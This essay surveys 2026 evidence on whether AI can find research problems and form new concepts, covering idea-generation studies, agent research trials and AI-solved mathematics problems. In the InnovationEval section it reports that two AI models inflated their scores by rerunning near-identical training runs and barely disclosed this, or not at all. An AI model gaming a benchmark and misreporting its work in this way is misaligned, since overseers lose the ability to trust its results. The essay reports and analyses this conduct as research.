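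Ding trained a program to tell papers about open problems from ordinary ones by their words and phrases. The score measures how closely a text resembles the papers about open problems, not how many questions it contains, so a proof that ended with three excellent questions in plain language might score low.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of document scored. The main analysis relied on structured summaries of AI work, but Ding had complete original AI texts for five of the problems. On those five, with a slightly different scoring program, the human lead fell to 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.78. This interval is compatible with no difference or a fairly large one in either direction.

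Timing also matters, because people wrote their papers before AI reported its results, and an author who hasn't fully solved a problem has more reason to discuss what remains to be done. The human papers are also unevenly spread, with 35 of the 58 on two problems about fluids and only one each on five others. Ding cautions that the study measures how people and AI developers present research, not how either thinks. A better test would be to ask an AI system for follow-up questions after it had solved a problem, then have mathematicians rate them alongside human questions without knowing which were which.

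### Expert ratings before and after the work

Blind ratings of this kind exist for research ideas, though the AI ideas came from an older generation of models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 49 ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. They rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 on average against 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were about the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

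The human ideas were roughly typical for the researchers rather than their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing.

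A year later, the same team tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were executed. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, assigned at random within the topics each researcher preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

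| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas first scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, then lower in the follow-up. Their scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores, but the final gap is not significant when each idea counts once. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. The humans and the AI both worked within seven set topics, so neither had to decide which area was worth studying.

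This is a reason for caution about later results that look better for AI. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the problems from recent machine-learning papers, without the solutions, and had 20 experts compare the models' proposals with the published methods. Leaving out ties, the experts preferred the AI proposal in 65% of comparisons for originality and 74% for solving the problem. But the published methods had to work in experiments, and nobody had tested the AI proposals. The study also supplied the problems, so at most it shows that models can propose original solutions to problems somebody else has found.

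### Whether models keep having the same ideas

A good question is less valuable when every copy of every model generates it. In the 2024 study, Claude wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were clearly different from the others, even though the prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models also give similar answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. When asked to write a metaphor about time, for example, most models wrote that it was a river. They scored the similarity of pairs of answers on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different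 models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a style and often a length, even when they express different ideas, such as calling time a river or a thief. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

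Neither team had a human comparison, which matters because people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most came from language models.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine models. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave the models their titles and abstracts, and asked for a new idea. An AI annotator then labelled the reason each idea was worth pursuing. Connecting separate lines of work was the aim of 12% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model.

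In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main action in 34% of their ideas and 2% of the human ones. People were much more likely to replace one part of an existing method or to separate two things that earlier work had treated as one. The models were repeatedly using what Boden calls combinational creativity. This pattern also fits Ding's finding that AI accounts contain more about links between fields.

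The prompt encouraged this to some extent by asking for gaps *across* the papers. Chen and colleagues got the same pattern with other prompts, but no human author had started from just those few abstracts and a request for an idea. The human ideas also came from thousands of teams, so the comparison can't show whether a model is narrower than a single scientist, who may also have a favourite approach.

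Similar starting ideas can lead to different research. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini a record of 843 conversation turns between the founder of an app project and an AI assistant. Each model proposed five research problems, and Çögenli chose a direction that their lists had in common, which was how people keep a long project going when the AI forgets earlier conversations. Çögenli then developed this problem into two papers, one with Claude and one with ChatGPT, and dropped the Gemini version because Gemini had not reliably processed the whole record.

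The paper written with Claude ended up being about the work people do to keep the collaboration usable, while the one written with ChatGPT was about the state of the project itself, which was scattered across different places and kept changing. Both changed direction when a way of analysing the record failed and had to be replaced. The case illustrates how much problem-finding happens after a project has begun. But it is poor evidence about differences between models, because the same researcher guided both papers and there was only one per model. Two papers written with Claude might have diverged just as much. The shared starting point isn't strong evidence that the models are alike either, because Çögenli was looking for one.

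### Whether prompting or mixing models helps

A model that keeps giving the same answer may be unable to find others, or it may be able to find them but rarely give them. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested this using puzzles with a known set of correct solutions. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, each returned one solution far more often than the rest. On one type of puzzle, any two models had the same most common solution 63% to 91% of the time, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But the three main models could find the solutions they rarely gave. When the researchers added clues that ruled out everything except one of these solutions, the models found it at least 95% of the time.

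The favourite was often the solution that a simple search would reach first. Such a search fills in the item with the fewest options and tries the possible values in the order the puzzle lists them. Hou and Tang therefore shuffled the order in which they presented the puzzle or told the model to search. They measured the variety of the answers as

breadth = 1 / [B × (q₁² + q₂² + … + q_B²)]

where B is the number of correct solutions and each q is the share of correct answers that give one of them. For a puzzle with four solutions, breadth is 25% if the model always gives the same one, 50% if it divides its answers evenly between two, and 100% if it uses all four equally. Shuffling raised breadth by 11 to 49 percentage points, more than asking the model to choose at random. It didn't help with scheduling meetings, where the models tended to pick the earliest possible time in whatever order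 the options came.

Research questions have no complete list of good answers, so nobody can check, as they can with the puzzles, whether a model could have reached the answers it missed. But the puzzles suggest that changing the material a model is given may work better than telling it to be original.

The evidence on whether telling a model to be original helps is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers became more varied by their measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

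More information and longer reasoning didn't help AI models with research ideas. When Chen and colleagues gave two models summaries of full papers instead of abstracts, the models' ideas moved slightly further from the human pattern. Letting the models reason at length made the ideas narrower still. The share that connected separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71% for one model and from 52% to 59% for the other.

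Mixing ideas from different models would do little to reduce this tendency. Each of the nine models proposed connecting separate lines of work at least 47% of the time, about four times the human rate, so any mixture of their ideas would do so at least that often. The two models that Chen and colleagues examined closely also produced ideas more similar to each other than to the human idea from the same starting papers. A mixture might still add variety in subject or detail, which these labels don't measure.

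Giving each copy of a model a different starting point looks more promising. Mao's best method did this in effect, because GPT-4.1 received a different pair of conflicting papers for each question. Mao didn't measure how varied the questions were, so this is only a plausible guess. People would also still have to do part of the work, since in Mao's method a person decided to look for conflicts between papers.

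## How AI agents handle open-ended research projects

Most research projects go wrong at some point. An expected effect fails to appear, or a simpler method works just as well, and the researcher has to decide whether to repair the plan, change the question or start again. Two trials published in 2026 examined what AI agents did when their first ideas failed. The agents received a research question and a generous budget.

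### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation, because an agent works on the same question as a human study that it can't see. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. For each paper, those researchers wrote a central question from it without hinting at a promising approach.

One question the agent had to answer was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These traits are fairly stable tendencies, such as being formal or cheerful.

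The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, even though the right answers for the new data were unknown. The alarm also had to stay silent when a change did no harm, for example if a hospital began to see younger patients but the model was just as accurate for them.

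Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for running experiments, and access to the web. It could also hand work to subagents and get AI reviews of its drafts. Its goal was a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would:

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
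|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves. This surprised the team's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who had made a prediction expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both graders were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

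### What happened when the first ideas failed

Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personality agent planned to compare three methods and spend 42 hours exploring, but it settled on the first after five hours because a quick test gave some positive results. The alarm agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that signals from inside the model did not help.

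Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the alarm paper, agreed that the signals the agent tried don't work, because he had found the same in his own research. But he objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that no such signal could work.

The agents also relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The alarm paper recommended a simpler alarm that did not use the model's internals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes.

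Small experiments can also make good ideas look bad. Suppose an agent has three ideas that would all work, but its experiments are so small that each has only a 30% chance of showing that the idea works. The agent will drop its first idea 70% of the time and all three about 34% of the time (0.7³). The agents in the trial began with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so each time they rejected an idea too early, they moved on to a less ambitious one.

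The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, it told the alarm agent that failing with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that the model's internals offered no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's objection. But it mixed such criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, responding by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, what remained was narrower and less interesting.

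One unexplained side result in the personality paper might have led the agent to a better, adjacent problem. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. The agent found that training a model only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect. Africa thought this was significant because it was unexpected, though he suspected that the agent's small training sets were partly responsible. The agent's own reviewer seems to have dismissed the finding, calling a similar result "close to definitional".

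### A second model and the limits of the trial

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This time, if the agent stopped early, the software gave it a new review and made it continue. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It did find a dataset with a real change in it, which was an improvement, but again made no new contribution.

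This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model or one piece of software caused the failures. But there were still only two questions, and a bug in the main runs forced the team to reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times. Each reset lost some of what the agent had been working on. The team doesn't think this mattered much, because the two papers failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets.

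The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Africa wrote in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is not a neutral standard. But reviewers who disagree about borderline papers can still recognise a bad one, and specific faults, such as the drop from 0.76 to 0.60, don't depend on the graders' tastes. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they have released the reviews so that others can judge.

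A bigger gap is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power. Few doctoral students could write a good conference paper in six days either, so the grades alone don't show that agents are worse than people at research. The agents' behavior is more revealing than their grades, since a student with four days left and a string of bad reviews would probably have tried something else.

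### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI ran the other trial, InnovationEval, in which agents must produce an invention instead of a paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, published in October. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight specialised chips for about 16 days, and no internet access.

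The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper. Each model's score was its technique's improvement as a percentage of SDPO's. If SDPO raised performance from 50 to 60, for example, a technique that raised it to 55 would score 50%.

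Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that didn't come from the technique itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless technique scores 50 on average, but chance moves each run up or down by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of ten runs will then score about 53 on average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

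The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved much better. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this sort of cheating and found none that was significant. The personality agent ran the test that overturned its own main claim. Sol took part in both trials, and on the alarm project it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The difference in its behaviour may therefore come from the task, because InnovationEval gave it a number to beat, while the alarm project had no single score that it could raise by luck.

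### Why knowing the answer was not enough

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye expected the task to be easier for these models because they didn't need to invent anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without attributing the idea to another source. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

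Owen and Bye rightly conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's failure also shows how closely the two are connected. It abandoned a good idea that people had already made work, so the problem must have been in the code, the settings or the size of the experiments. An agent that can't distinguish a bad idea from a bad attempt at a good one will also throw away good ideas of its own, and it may look to observers as if it never had any.

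We can't tell whether this happened in the alarm project, because nobody knows whether a better alarm of that kind exists. Fable 5.1's case is clearer. It also had a reason to persist that an inventor usually lacks, because it was rebuilding a published technique and knew that the technique had worked for somebody. An inventor testing a new idea has to decide how many failures are enough to justify giving up.

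The result has limits. People also often struggle to rebuild a published technique because papers leave out details, and a model that has memorised a paper may have memorised only parts of it. InnovationEval has also used only one human technique so far. Nor does the result show that better testing would have led the models to good ideas. Neither of the models that had to invent a technique came up with a useful new one.

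### Fast progress on a related measure

These trials tested models from the middle of 2026, and AI has been improving very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. In its original results, this length doubled every four months for the leading models. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and say that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

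The trend in task length is more certain than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

METR also included some tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff judged the designs. This is closer to problem-finding than most tests, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. These two findings are hard to reconcile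 unless a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR.

The change over a year is still important because few comparisons cover this kind of work at two dates. It fits the view that the difference between people and AI can change. But two verbal ratings give only a very rough trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR has also studied people working with AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot shows that newer models help people more on a task with a fixed goal, but it doesn't show that a model could have chosen the goal.

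METR also studied how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

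The estimate could be right even though the papers failed, because a laboratory can go much faster when people choose the directions and AI does the programming and optimising. Kirgis and colleagues say that AI research may not need agents that can handle open-ended projects alone. A speed-up of this kind is therefore little evidence of whether AI can rescue a failing project.

### Newer models on real work

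Epoch has also tried newer models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This wasn't a research trial like InnovationEval, and a model could fall short of an employee for many reasons besides poor judgement. But the test does show that in November 2026 even the models with the best benchmark scores could not yet reliably replace professional researchers.

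Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks at OpenAI and Google that models complete 80% of the time with estimates from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. These estimates are extrapolations, and some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, benchmark tasks come with a clear goal and everything needed to reach it, which real work often lacks.

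### Poor management or a missing ability

The simplest explanation for the rejected papers is that the agents managed their projects badly. Both agents running Opus 4.8 left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Both agents exceeded the page limit, and only one used the paid review each had been given. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

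Better software or training could plausibly fix these ordinary weaknesses, and that would help, but they don't fully explain the results. Sol produced nothing new even though it couldn't stop early. The Opus agents got an extra 24 hours, which is included in the six days. The personality agent used some of that time for a nine-hour test of a new method, and when the test failed, it finished the paper with another negative result. The graders mainly criticized the agents' choice of data and experiments and the conclusions they drew, and the page limit had little to do with those complaints.

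The other explanation is that the agents couldn't see a problem differently once their first framing had failed. Sceptics predicted that agents would keep their original framing and patch it, and the agents mostly did. They could have given the question to a new subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

However, the alarm agent did reframe its problem. It began by trying to build an alarm and ended by arguing that one kind of alarm wouldn't work. This was a poor choice because its six failures couldn't support such a broad claim, but it let the agent keep all its earlier work. The instructions partly encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to report failure, and people under pressure to publish do much the same.

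Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an agent locked into its early beliefs. The evidence seems to favour a failure of judgement over a complete inability to think of alternatives. The agents had reasonable ideas at the start, and their reviewers identified the main faults. But the agents were bad at deciding how much a small experiment had shown, which criticism mattered most and when to discard finished work. These decisions are a large part of research taste, so the failures aren't minor.

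A fairly cheap experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the original question, the failed results and the reviews, and ask it for three different ways to approach the problem. The people who wrote the human paper could then rate these alongside approaches from other researchers, without knowing which were which. If the model's approaches were good, the agents would have an ability they weren't using, much as the models in Hou and Tang's puzzles could find solutions that they rarely gave. If the approaches were consistently poor, more time and better project management would be unlikely to help.

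## Whether AI forms new concepts

A new concept changes the terms in which a field states its problems, as Euler's vertices and edges did. Mathematics is the obvious place to look for one from an AI, because AI solved many famous problems there in 2026. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved ones. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026, all with AI. But the Fields medallists regard a solution as only a proxy for new ideas, so the count doesn't show whether any of the 13 contains a new concept.

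### Who did what in five results

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who chose it for the AI | Human part in the solution | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved in May) | Paul Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI | OpenAI credits its model with the counterexample | Algebraic number theory applied to a question in geometry |
| Erdős problem 1196 (April) | Erdős, 1966 | Liam Price, an amateur | Price supplied only the problem statement | A link between whole numbers and probability |
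| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000, about much older equations | OpenAI | The announcement started a dispute over authorship | Unclear so far |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (refuted in October) | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic reports none in finding the core of its algorithm | A much faster method for a standard logic problem |
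| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Alpöge framed the question and steered repeated attempts | Nobody knows yet |

People posed all five problems and chose them for the AI, so none of these results is evidence that AI finds good problems. In May, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, called choosing a problem "more a judgement call" and said he expected people to keep doing it for a while. But a solver can form a new concept while working on someone else's problem, as Euler did.

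### The proof of Erdős problem 1196

The shortest of the five proofs is the easiest to examine. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) describes how Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as the primes or {6, 10, 15}. Each number *a* in the set has a weight of 1/(*a* log *a*), where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős asked whether any excess of the total weight over 1 must shrink to zero as the smallest number in the set grows.

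People who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT kept the original formulation in whole numbers, but Terence Tao told Castelvecchi that its solution implicitly linked numbers with probability. A random walk is one way to make such a link explicit.

The walk starts at a very large number and keeps dividing. Suppose it has reached 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3. It now divides by 2, 4 or 3, which takes it to 6, 3 or 4. The probabilities are log 2/log 12, log 2/log 12 and log 3/log 12 (about 28%, 28% and 44%). They add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12, and the same rule works for every whole number above 1.

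Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones. The walk can't visit two members of a primitive set, because one would divide the other, so its chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. If the walk starts at a suitably random place far enough out, its chance of visiting a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*). That is the weight in Erdős's question, so the weights can't add up to much more than 1.

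Number theorists have used the rule about logarithms since the nineteenth century, and random walks are standard in probability, but combining them for this problem was new. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity of a very good kind. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, as calling the proof a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant arguments. Lichtman also compared it to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is critical of the hype about AI, called the proof only "reasonably interesting".

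In Lichtman's comparison, everyone who worked on the problem seems to have made the same first move, and the model made a different one. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial stayed too close to their own first ideas. A model may therefore depart from people's usual approach more easily than from its own.

### Unit distances and number systems

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May drew more attention. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

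In a large square grid of *n* points with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs at that distance. If the spacing is 1/5 instead, a point five steps away along a row or column is at distance 1, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/√325 gives each such point 24 neighbours at distance 1, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²).

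Erdős used grids of this kind and thought that nothing could do much better. He conjectured a limit of

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The exponent gets closer and closer to 1 as *n* grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements that beat this limit.

It used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems such as the numbers x + y√−5 that illustrated Lamé's mistake about Fermat's theorem. The essay on Schneier on Security argues that an expert in that field looking for a counterexample would probably have found one. But such experts had no particular reason to look at this problem, and most people who did were trying to prove the conjecture. A model trained on texts about both subjects doesn't depend on the right specialist taking an interest in the problem.

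Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, rates the result more highly. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, he considers it a real conceptual advance. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions and didn't find its answer by brute force, though it was still combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas", although his remark appeared in OpenAI's own announcement.

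These judgements differ less than they seem to. Everyone agrees that the main materials were old and that nobody had combined them this way. They disagree over whether a small abstraction made for one proof counts as a new concept. There may be no exact answer, since Boden conceded that there is no sharp line between exploring a way of thinking and transforming it. A practical test is whether the abstraction proves useful on other problems.

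### Proofs that nobody has read

The autumn's results are much larger, and for that reason they are harder to use as evidence about concepts.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem can be pictured as *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Cleverer methods reduce this to 2^(cn) for some *c* below 1. The hypothesis was that *c* can't be made arbitrarily small. The AI refuted it by finding a method whose running time, for every positive *c*, falls below 2^(cn) once *n* is large enough.

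Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October 2026 without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days later. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These proofs are a good sign for human understanding and suggest that specialists could quickly restate the method in terms they already had. This doesn't rule out a new concept, since a good one often looks obvious once someone points it out.

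The Navier–Stokes result has already led to a stronger and more striking one. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down even when no external force drives the fluid. Removing a condition, in this case the external force, is one of Pólya's standard moves. But the unforced case was already part of the question that interested mathematicians, so nobody can credit an AI with posing it.

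Alpöge posted a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the primes, with four pages of explanation. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He estimates that a version for human readers would run past 250,000 pages. Pagel thinks the proof almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but no human has read the whole thing and nobody knows where those links are.

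Good concepts usually shorten proofs. Euler's rule, for example, replaced a list of more than a trillion routes with a count of odd numbers. The Riemann proof's length of 250,000 pages is therefore some reason to doubt that its concepts are good. But formal proofs spell out many steps that people leave out, and the first proof of a theorem is often far longer than later ones. For now, the Riemann proof isn't evidence for or against the view that AI forms new concepts.

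### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A few famous results may be unrepresentative, but OpenAI has also released a much larger collection. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error.

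Solving or making partial progress on 9% of problems that people had left unsolved is remarkable, though the share solved outright is lower. The results are also easier to interpret than the Riemann proof, because the model worked from single prompts and nobody steered it through most of the problems.

But the model was given the 4,000 problems, and the 9% measures how often it could make progress on a question framed in someone else's terms. A model could reach even 90% without forming a concept that anyone would want to reuse.

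The collection could still help researchers find a new concept. Concepts are often useful for more than one problem, as ideal numbers were, so researchers could look for a definition that is missing from the existing literature but recurs across several of the manuscripts. Just under half of the results came with Lean proofs, in which every definition has a name and software can count how often later steps rely on it. A new definition that shortened proofs in three unrelated areas would be much better evidence of concept formation than another famous theorem. The same search would work on the 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis.

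### Whether AI has built a new theory

An August 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security sorts AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and the others apply existing techniques that experts hadn't known of or hadn't thought to use there. The writers found no substantial new conceptual framework in either group. They accept that choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, and they expect AI to develop the kind that produces such frameworks "sooner rather than later".

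In May, François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the start-up Axiom Math, told Physics World more bluntly that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". He expected breakthroughs in theory to depend on mathematicians for some time. Thomas Bloom, who tracks solutions to Erdős's problems, knew of nothing interesting that AI had done in category theory, an especially abstract field known for connecting distant parts of mathematics.

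Statements from the spring of 2026 about AI's limits need some caution. In the same month, Castelvecchi reported that models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind thought that ten pages might come soon but that a hundred was beyond them. The Riemann proof came six months later. Litt had been puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning weren't already making big discoveries, and by November they were. But these advances are in the length and difficulty of proofs, and the claim about new theories could remain true even as proofs continue to improve.

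The best candidate for a counterexample may be a result that came after the essay. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that about *n*^2.81 are enough, and others have since lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many hoped it could reach 2. Pagel reports that on 24 November OpenAI announced a proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4.

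A faster method would prove only half of this, because a full proof must also show that no method does better, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians had no technique for showing that the exponent was above 2 at all. A proof must therefore contain something they didn't have, and it is hard to see how it could be a routine use of known tools. Specialists would have to judge whether that something is a concept others can use or a huge argument that works only once.

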